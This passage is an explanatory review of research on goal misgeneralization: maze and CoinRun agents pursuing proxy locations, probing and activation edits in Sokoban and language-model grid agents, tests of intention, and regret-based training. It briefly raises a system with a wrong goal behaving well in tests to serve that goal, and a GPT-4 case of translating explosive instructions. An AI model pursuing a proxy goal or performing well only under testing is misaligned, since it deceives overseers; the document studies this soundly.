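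These tests cover only a few pairs of mazes, and the researchers judged the results by looking at maps of the mouse's moves. A stricter test would use two mazes of different sizes, with the cheese either at the same place on the screen but in different parts of the mazes, or in the same part of each maze but at different places on the screen.

The top-right vector transfers more widely. Turner took it from one maze and it worked in another, although in a third the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. The vector from a very small maze, described earlier, drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. That also fits the idea that the vector represents a corridor, since the small maze's new corridor would have been near the middle of the picture.

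### What a successful edit proves

If changing an activation changes the agent's destination in a predictable way, the later layers must respond to that activation, which a probe can't establish. But this doesn't prove that the network normally chooses its destination the same way, or that the edited activations are the only ones involved.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an edit can succeed by an unnatural route. They found that common editing methods often push activations outside their normal range, and they built a small network to show why this matters. One unit in it computes

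max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

from four activations. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all of them, so it never affects the network's normal decisions.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output becomes 0.5. The network now classifies the input as A, as the experimenter intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in classifying real class A inputs.

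This objection applies to the edit to channel 55, since +5.5 is far above the channel's usual values. It applies less to the earlier resampling experiment, which used values the network itself had produced, although these can still be combined in ways the network wouldn't normally produce.

An edit can succeed without using the model's normal mechanism, and its size alone cannot show whether this happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could tell which successful edits depended on those pathways. Measuring how far an edit moved the activations from their natural values did not reliably identify these edits, and on one of the two tasks simple distance measures did worse than chance.

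In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of such reliance in at most 0.8% of successful edits. The figure was about 30% in one setting with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the search for effective edits could not use the main directions in which the activations normally vary. Mini and colleagues tuned only the size of their edits, which reduces the risk, but nobody has run this check on the maze network.

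Editing part of a model can also change its behaviour even when that part isn't necessary for the behaviour. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that writes programs in several steps. They identified 122 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) whose outputs represent the next step. Copying those outputs into the model as it worked on a program in another programming language usually made it carry out the same step there.

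The model kept most of its performance when these 122 heads were the only ones in the upper layers with access to the description of the next step. But it also did nearly as well when the researchers blocked only those 122 heads. Performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Similarly, editing the cheese channels can redirect the mouse, but those channels are not the network's only source of information about the cheese.

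### Edits to other agents

Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent by editing its planned route. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same area, then added vectors from their probes to the agent's activations for particular squares. The vectors marked the short route as one the agent would not take and the first square of the long route as one it would. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for vectors from untrained probes. Making it push a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

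These rates are easier to interpret than normalized path probabilities because they count completed levels. But the agent's destination stayed the same, so the experiment shows control over its route, not its goal.

Researchers have also applied activation edits to robot navigation. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) edited the activations of a trained policy for groups of robots while it ran, and found that the edits had to preserve activations related to each robot's own motion, or the policy would output movements the robot could not make. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy learns which edits to make from moment to moment, because a useful edit depends on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. A fixed cheese vector works in the maze partly because the cheese and the camera stay still.

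The later work most similar to the maze experiments used π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) left the instruction unchanged but edited the activations for the words that specified the goal. In simulation, adding a fixed difference vector made the robot complete the other task instead of the instructed one in 5 to 9 of 10 runs, and in 8 to 10 when they doubled the vector. Random vectors of the same size never did this.

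The researchers also replaced the activations at different depths. The edit worked up to layer 6 when the words gave an object's location, such as "on the stove", but only up to layer 2 when they named the object. When they also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13 in both cases. This suggests that information about the goal spreads from the words to the image as the network processes them. The difference between location and identity is less certain, because it comes from two sets of tasks that also differed in other ways.

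Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes in which the robot usually failed without an instruction, because editing the words of an instruction cannot redirect a robot that does not depend on them. In the set of tasks that specified objects by location, the robot succeeded in 61 of 100 runs even with no instruction.

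## From a position on a map to the next move

Editing the cheese channels can change where the mouse goes, so the later layers must turn a position in the picture into a move from the mouse's square. In an open room, subtracting the mouse's position from the cheese's is enough to choose a move. In the first worked example, the difference was (4, 2), so going right or up brings the mouse closer to the cheese.

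Walls can make this rule fail. Suppose a room is three squares wide and three high, with the mouse at (0, 1), the cheese at (2, 2), and walls on the top two squares of the middle column. The difference is (2, 1), which again suggests going right or up. But a wall blocks the square to the right, and going up leads to a dead end, so the mouse has to go down first.

One way to find it is to count steps outwards from the cheese. The cheese's square gets 0, its open neighbours get 1, their open neighbours get 2, and so on.

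| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 6 | wall | 0 (cheese) |
| Row 1 | 5 (mouse) | wall | 1 |
| Row 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The mouse moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number, which is the one below. The numbers don't depend on where the mouse is, so a network could compute them in map coordinates and use the mouse's position only at the end, to look up the right square. It would never have to subtract one position from the other. Convolution suits this method because each pass of a small filter carries information from a square to its neighbours.

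Each square could also hold an arrow towards its lowest neighbour. An arrow is correct only for its own square. For example, "down" is right at (0, 1) but wrong at (2, 0), where the mouse should go up. The cheese's position is useful from every square, but only to a network that can work out the route.

### Direction channels in the maze network

An independent researcher looked in the last convolutional layer before the dense layers for a stage that comes after the cheese-tracking channels. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall. The path to the cheese started upward in one maze and to the right in the other.

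Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. Its activations were high only around the mouse. Across rotated copies of both mazes, they summed to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up and to about 10 or less when it did not. Channel 73 responded in the same way to paths that led right. Other channels seemed to represent left, down or a pair of directions, but the researcher tested only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

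The next test used 25 by 25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square, and kept only cases in which channel 73's activations summed to more than 30. When the cheese was in the 5 by 5 training region, going right led to the cheese in 98% of these cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the top-right corner in 67%. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both conditions. The results for channel 121 and "up" were nearly the same.

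The dense layers therefore treat a strong "go right" signal the same way wherever it leads, and the error is in the signal itself. Channels halfway through the network still mark the cheese when it is outside the training region, so the switch from cheese to corner probably happens in the convolutional layers between those channels and the dense layers. A gap in what these convolutional layers learned is therefore more likely than one explanation suggested earlier, that the dense layers never learned to respond to cheese at the bottom left.

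This narrows the failure down to a stretch of the network but doesn't explain why the channels point to the corner. The researcher notes that the comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region.

Setting channel 121 to zero tested whether it affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse reached the cheese in 52% of runs with the edit and 40% without it, so the channel does influence the mouse's moves. The mouse seldom needs to go up to reach that corner, so weakening any upward push would probably help. Repeating the test with the cheese at the top left would show how much the edit lowers the success rate when going up helps.

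No single channel carries the whole signal. Setting 16 of the most important channels to zero changed the mouse's move probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

### How the Sokoban network extends a plan

In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the conversion from place to direction through the network's weights as well as its activations. The network has three convolutional layers with memory, which it runs through three times before each move. Of the 59 channels that hold routes, 20 are for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. A high activation in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

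A simplified row of five squares shows how a plan grows. There is a box on the first square and a target on the last, so the agent has to push right from each of the first four. The network starts by marking both ends of the route in its "box right" channel:

(1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

One filter copies activations a square to the right, which extends the route forwards from the box. Another copies them a square to the left, which extends it backwards from the target. After one pass the two parts meet:

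(1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The first filter would also mark the last square, where the box should stop, but the network cancels this with a negative value at the target.

Other filters let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along a blocked route, erasing it. When two routes compete for a box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one route is left.

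Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones. The short-range figure may be lower because negative values there have other uses, such as choosing between routes.

The agent normally prefers short routes, and this preference seems to be a by-product of how plans grow, because shorter routes usually connect first. In one level, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, which someone who knew only that the agent prefers short routes would not have predicted. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, the network chose the shorter.

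The network still has to turn its plan into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one of the agent's "down" channels copies the box's "down" channel, shifted one square up. Four other channels, one for each direction, keep only the activation at the agent's square. Another four spread that activation over the whole board, where the dense layers read it. The "down" signal then means "go down" wherever the agent is, much like the signals in the maze network's last convolutional layer.

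Editing these last two groups of channels made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases. High rates are unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output. The 86.3% rate for the box channels is better evidence about planning, because those channels hold the route.

Bush and colleagues had earlier decoded similar plans from the same kind of network. Besides their probes for box pushes, they trained probes to predict the direction, if any, in which the agent would next step onto each square. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

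Their edits, described earlier, made the agent follow the longer of two routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that most of the levels they used don't require long-term planning, and reports that harder levels needed a more precise kind of edit. The decoding results may be easier to reproduce than the edits. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network but not the paper, and the agents rediscovered more of the paper's probing results than its intervention results.

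The plans use the board's frame. Their directions are relative to the board, and each cell of a channel corresponds to a square of the board, though some channels are shifted by a constant offset of up to two squares. Bush and colleagues also found plans in levels with no agent on the board, which would be hard to explain if the network measured positions from the agent. But the board always fills the picture, so these experiments can't distinguish an allocentric frame from a screen-fixed one.

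### A language model on a text grid

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a text-based grid world and write out some reasoning before each move. The 300 grids had numbered rows and columns. They ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open rooms to mazes. The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes.

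The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. A strong tendency to go right would have shown up if most of the goals had been on the right. But if the goals lay evenly in all directions, the tendency would help on some grids and hurt on others, and mirroring would only exchange the two groups, so the average could stay the same despite the bias. Splitting the results by the direction of the goal would be a more sensitive test.

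A useless key did affect the model's moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate on these grids was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

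Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must get the key before opening a door. Using the same prompt with an unfamiliar object in place of the key would help distinguish these explanations.

The coarse map described earlier came from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The researchers trained probes to identify what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares. On 11 by 11 grids, it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess for the goal's location was less than two squares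 off on average, even on the largest grids.

The probe used the grid's coordinates, but this doesn't show that the model uses them too. A nonlinear probe could combine the agent's position with the goal's position relative to the agent, and so recover an allocentric map from a partly egocentric code.

Most of the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors come from a blurred map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But in an open area, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some errors look sensible. Maps decoded from other grids would provide a baseline. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map.

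After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, although the probe got only 7.3% of five-move sequences right, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in the same model on a fixed 9 by 9 grid. A probe placed the agent within one square of its true position in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after it. The activations just before the answer therefore contain less of the map, but it may not have disappeared, since the model can still look back at the grid in its prompt.

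### Editing the language model

Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that a different move was best. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer changed the move if the edit covered either the grid's text or the position just before the answer. Replacing the activations for the grid's text in every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents the goal.

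Changing the model's written reasoning affected its moves much more than editing its activations did. Okcu and colleagues gave the model one grid position with part of the reasoning it had written for another. The model then gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random vector. Much of the information that determines the model's direction is therefore in text it has already written, which editing a few activations doesn't change.

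Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models on 5 by 5 grids revealed as the agent moved. They trained a linear probe to estimate how far the agent would be from the goal after each of the four possible moves. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe identified the best move in nearly every case, including 37.5% of cases in which the model chose a worse one. These grids are much easier than those of Arghal and colleagues, but the contrast in results suggests that the model may encode the quality of its possible next moves more simply than it encodes a map.

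Pushing activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with an edit based on how activations changed when they marked a square as blocked or free, particularly in later layers. When the probe chose the move and this edit promoted it, GPT-OSS-20B solved 64 of 100 test grids instead of 58, and the smaller Qwen model solved 30 instead of 14. Some of the gain may come from an extra rule that replaced impossible moves with the probe's best legal one.

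### Where each network holds place and direction

| | Maze network | Sokoban network | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Cheese channels halfway through | Channels for targets and other objects | A blurred map at the end of the prompt |
| Direction | Last convolutional layer, around the mouse | Route channels across the board, then channels for the next move | Activations after reasoning, and the reasoning text |
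| Supported by intervention | Cheese channels redirect the mouse; "go up" affects its moves | Route channels control moves and hold the plan over time | Reasoning text changes the move |
| Supported by decoding or correlation | The meaning of most direction channels | Plans improve with extra time | The map and the multi-step plan |

Researchers have the most complete account of the Sokoban network, because they have traced how it gets from the objects on the board to the agent's next move and edited several stages of that process. In the maze network, they have examined only the first and last stages. The maze network's direction channels are active only around the mouse, so they resemble the Sokoban network's next-move channels more than its route channels.

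If the maze network also has route channels, they should lie between the cheese channels and the last convolutional layer, where the corner seems to override the cheese. One could look for them by keeping the maze and the cheese fixed, moving the mouse, and checking which activations stay the same along the path to each destination. Finding routes to both the cheese and the corner would suggest that the network plans both and then selects one. If only the route to the corner appears, the network has dropped the cheese before planning.

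## Whether these agents have a location goal

The word "goal" can be a convenient summary of what an agent does, or a claim about what makes the agent do it. jbkjr and Langosco meant it as a summary, defining an agent's behavioural objective as whatever the agent appears to be optimising. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. The CoinRun and maze agents fit at least three descriptions. They may have one wrong goal, several goals that become active in different situations, or no goal and only a learned tendency to move in a certain way.

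### One wrong goal

The formal criterion that Langosco and colleagues use for goal-directed behaviour compares two families of explanation for a path. In the "agent" family, something has a goal and heads for it. In the "device" family, a fixed rule turns whatever is in view directly into a move. Each family gives the path τ a probability:

*p*(agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × *η*(*R*), summed over all goals *R*

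*p*(device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × *η*(*d*), summed over all rules *d*

Here *η* is the weight of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent family gives the policy's paths the higher probability on average.

Langosco and colleagues calculated this for paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. The rules could respond only to whether the square directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both families allowed for some random moves.

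| Behaviour | −ln *p*(agent) | −ln *p*(device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the agent family makes the path e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable. If the two families start with equal weight, the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), which is above 0.9999. The policy in the third row moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to reach its memorised route. Any particular sequence of 50 random choices among four moves has probability (1/4)^50, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. The device family therefore does about as well as pure chance, and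 the agent family does slightly worse.

The researchers scripted all these paths. The misgeneralizing path is the shortest route to the old goal, written to imitate the maze agent. The table shows that the criterion sorts clear cases correctly, but it is not evidence about any trained network. The result also depends on which rules the device family contains. One of them is "Move right whatever is ahead", so the same test might well class the CoinRun actor as a device. Nobody has run the test on CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

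*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method is explicitly based on the intentional stance, which holds that there is no observer-independent answer to whether a system is an agent. On that view, the test ranks descriptions and does not detect anything inside the network.

Even if an agent passes, someone still has to determine which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. A mouse that heads for cheese might be seeking this piece, any piece, or only cheese it can eat now. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a smaller problem for prediction than their conclusion suggests, because a level can test for any extra condition that changes what the agent does somewhere, and a forecaster can ignore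 the rest.

### Several goals in different contexts

Alex Turner and the other researchers who studied the 5 by 5 network argue that it has no single goal. They start from what earned reward in training. An agent with the goal "go to the corner" would not have earned full reward, because it would often have missed the cheese. The goal "go to the top-right 5 by 5 region" doesn't specify what to do on arrival, and the mouse earns nothing until it touches the cheese. An agent with the goal "go to the cheese" would have earned full reward, but the trained mouse often ignores cheese outside the top-right region.

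Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, not all of which would maximise reward on their own, and that each becomes stronger in certain situations, such as when cheese is near. This is a central idea of shard theory, which calls these context-dependent goals shards. Turner accepts that the argument does not apply to the network trained with cheese always in the exact corner square, because going to that square is a complete goal and earned full reward.

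The best reply is that one goal can have more structure than these candidates. Suppose the mouse values cheese less the farther it is from the top right, and always values the corner a little. This single ranking of outcomes determines what the mouse does on arrival and is consistent with the mouse ignoring distant cheese, and a mouse that followed it would have earned full reward in training. A simpler ranking, with one fixed value for cheese and another for the corner, does not fit the decision-square statistics.

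A ranking with enough conditions can fit any behaviour, so the reply needs a test that it could fail. One such test is to have the mouse choose between two pieces of cheese. Suppose that, with all paths equally long, the mouse prefers cheese at place A to the corner by odds of 9 to 1, and cheese at place B to the corner by 3 to 1. Under the scoring model that Brown and Young used for objects, it should prefer A to B by 9/3, or 3 to 1. If cheese near the corner strengthens a general pursuit of cheese, the mouse's choices need not follow this rule. Brown and Young's agents had largely coherent preferences between objects, but nobody has tried the same test with places. Until someone does, "several goals" and "one goal that depends on position" are about equally good descriptions of this network. The single ranking makes riskier predictions, which would count in its favour if they turned out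 to be right.

### No goal, only a tendency

When jbkjr and Langosco first published the CoinRun result, Jacob Hilton commented that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The later experiment with the permeable wall counts against this, since the agent ran through the wall and kept going. The description "go right and avoid whatever kills you" predicts that result without including any outcome the agent is trying to bring about.

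*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

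Nobody can read an agent's preferences directly, so they also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version of their definition of intention to CoinRun. The usual agent still heads for the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. In the same situation, an agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, which they take to show that it did intend to get the coin. They add that the usual agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because they could not check every combination of outcomes.

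Another weakness is that putting a coin nearby makes it easy to get but does not guarantee it. To guarantee it, the game would have to award the coin whichever way the agent moved. These agents have no memory, so they could respond to the guarantee only if the picture showed that the coin was already won. An agent that keeps going may therefore be indifferent to the outcome or unaware that it has been secured. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the underlying assumption that the agent and the observer share a model of the situation.

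The same test applies to places. An agent that intends to be at the end wall has no reason to move once it is there. The permeable wall comes close to this test, because the agent was beside a visible wall. The agent always carried on, which is good evidence that the actor does not intend to be at the wall, although the situation was unfamiliar to it.

A simple tendency to move up and right does not explain the mouse's behavior in the maze, because the mouse also goes left or down when the route to the corner requires it. A tendency to choose whichever route ends farthest up and to the right includes a destination and predicts the same moves as a location proxy. The small decision-tree agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which got stuck when the layout changed, is a better example of an agent with no goal.

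### Whether channel 55 encodes a belief or a desire

Mini and colleagues called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, because editing it redirects the mouse. One reader objected that the channel more likely encodes a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's information about the cheese's location, but not its desire for cheese.

Turner replied that motivation has to consist of simpler operations that do not look like motivation. On this account, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse to a target and makes the target follow the cheese. The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs could control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs may affect its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict,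 whereas changing its values might reliably give it a new aim, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. Turner agreed.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. The first is based on what the state carries information about, and the second on what the state is used for. Channel 55 satisfies both, since its activations follow the cheese and also influence where the mouse goes. But this does not settle whether the channel represents a belief that the cheese is there or a desire to go there, because both lead to the same moves in a mouse that always wants cheese.

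Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. In the maze network, the activations in channel 55 would plausibly be the belief about where the cheese is, and the desire would be in the weights of later layers that turn this information into movement towards the cheese. The existing evidence favours this reading, because the cheese channels still mark the cheese in mazes where the mouse goes to the corner instead, as we would expect of a belief but not of a currently active desire.

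Neither word has to imply a mind. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that on some philosophers' theories a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs.

An experiment could separate the two readings by training an agent that sometimes has to avoid the cheese. A blue border could mean that cheese earns a reward and a red border that it incurs a penalty, with a safe exit elsewhere. Under the blue border, the channel should mark the cheese on either reading. Under the red border, it should still mark the cheese if it encodes a belief about the cheese's location, but mark the exit if it encodes a destination. As a second check, an experimenter could write a false position into the channel under the red border. The mouse should avoid that position if the channel encodes a belief and go there if it encodes a destination.

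### What each description predicts

The descriptions predict different behaviour in new situations. The table is based on the assumptions that the single goal is a fixed square of the map and that the tendency is to move up and right without planning a route.

| Change | One goal, a fixed square | Several goals | A tendency to go up and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves away from the square | Goes to the square | Depends on how near the cheese is to the mouse and to the top right | Goes up and right |
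| The mouse starts above and to the right of the square | Comes back | Comes back, unless cheese attracts it more | Moves farther away |
| New walls make a dead end up and to the right | Finds a way round | Finds a way round to whichever goal is stronger | Gets stuck |

The CoinRun actor behaves as in the last column, at least when it passes the wall. The maze agents find their way around walls, which rules out the last column for them. But nobody has run the second test on them in a map that extends beyond the old corner. For the 5 by 5 network, the first row favours several goals or a ranking that depends on position.

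Someone who mistakes a tendency for a location proxy will expect the agent to stop somewhere, but it may not. If the agent has several goals and a tester assumes it has only one, the tester may see it go to the cheese every time the cheese is near the corner and wrongly expect it to do the same across the whole maze.

### Whether the toy cases carry over to large models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin agent to explain how general-purpose AI systems can become misaligned. It describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which is not quite right because the agent runs past that location when it can. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that goal misgeneralization studies are the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously in AI systems. How well CoinRun supports this claim depends on how the agent's behaviour is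 described. A learned tendency to go right shows that training can produce competent, unintended behaviour, but it is weak evidence that an agent has acquired a goal of its own. The maze agents are better evidence because they reach the same place by different routes.

A more general argument does not depend on toy agents. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation, but for which there is some other situation where every policy that is best for the wrong goal is very bad for the intended one. A capable agent with the wrong goal would do perfectly in training, so if training can produce any capable agent that does perfectly, it can produce this one. This holds for a model of any size. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and it no longer applies to a pair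 of goals once training includes a situation where their best policies differ.

Brown and Young estimate which preferences an agent is likely to learn by giving each colour and shape a value and simulating how training changes those values. Their model, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. They hope to apply the approach to frontier models, which are also trained in several stages. So far they have tested it only in mazes, with one kind of network and one training algorithm. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and goals in a large model may not be separable in this way.

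The comparison between language models and the mouse is also limited because the mouse's aims are fixed when training ends, while a language model can take a new goal from each prompt. Associations from training may still interfere with that goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that their language model is attracted to useless keys because the goal in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Their explanation resembles the view that different goals are active in different contexts.

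They also warn that a system with the wrong goal could behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. Nothing suggests the maze agent can do this, so its behaviour is more straightforward evidence of its goals than a large model's would be.

The intention test can in principle be applied to language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying when the user said the word unprompted, but not when the user said "apple". In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations without choosing between them. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in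 which case it did not intend to teach the user. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. Moving a coin in a game can also have side effects, but an experimenter can check for them with control levels. It is much harder to change only one fact in a conversation.

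## Training methods that make agents follow the object

A designer who suspects that an agent will learn to seek the corner can put the cheese elsewhere in some training mazes. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough. But designers often don't know which proxy goal an agent will learn, and the game may rarely generate levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that search for such levels and use them more often. These methods work only if the game can generate such levels and the reward is correct in them.

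### How a corner-seeker survives training

Standard training optimises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops slightly short of the best possible average. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and training may stop anywhere within ε of the best average. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share afterwards, and suppose pursuing the proxy on such a level can lower the score by more than *C*.

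In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy that afterwards pursues the proxy as well as possible and scores more than β × *C* below the best possible score on the intended goal. In training, this policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α.

For example, suppose that 1% of the training mazes have cheese away from the corner, that training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, and that the best score in every maze is 1. A pure corner-seeker averages

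0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

and training can stop there. If the cheese is then away from the corner in every maze, the agent scores zero. With 5% distinguishing mazes, the corner-seeker would average 0.95 and training would have to continue.

The theorem doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, but it suggests that longer training should help by bringing the agent closer to the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish. When one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

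### Regret

An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own:

*G*(π, *θ*) = max *V*(π′, *θ*, *R*) − *V*(π, *θ*, *R*).

The corner-seeker in the example has an average regret of only 0.01 in training, but a regret of 1 on every distinguishing maze. Training for minimax expected regret minimizes a policy's expected regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it, as if an adversary examined the policy and then picked the levels. Against a corner-seeker, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese outside the corner, which would raise the expected regret from 0.01 to 1.

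The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will score within ε of the best possible on any later mix of levels. The adversary could have picked that mix, so the policy's regret on it cannot exceed its worst-case regret. In the mazes, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that sees the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every one. In a game such as CoinRun, where the camera hides most of the level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee can be weaker. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can pick.

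An adversary that selected mazes for low scores instead of high regret would pick mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Agents can't learn anything from these mazes because no agent can score in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low scores, and with most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable. The agents didn't even learn to reach cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that selects for high regret leaves it out.

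### Choosing levels by estimated regret

No program can check every possible level for regret, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the standard method with two approximations.

In domain randomisation, the standard method, the program generates a new batch of levels from a fixed mix, the agent plays them, and the program updates the policy. This method does not use regret.

Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of its cycles, the program generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret by having it play them without learning. New levels with high regret replace stored levels with low regret. In the other cycles, the agent trains on stored levels, mostly those with the highest regret, and the program updates its regret estimates.

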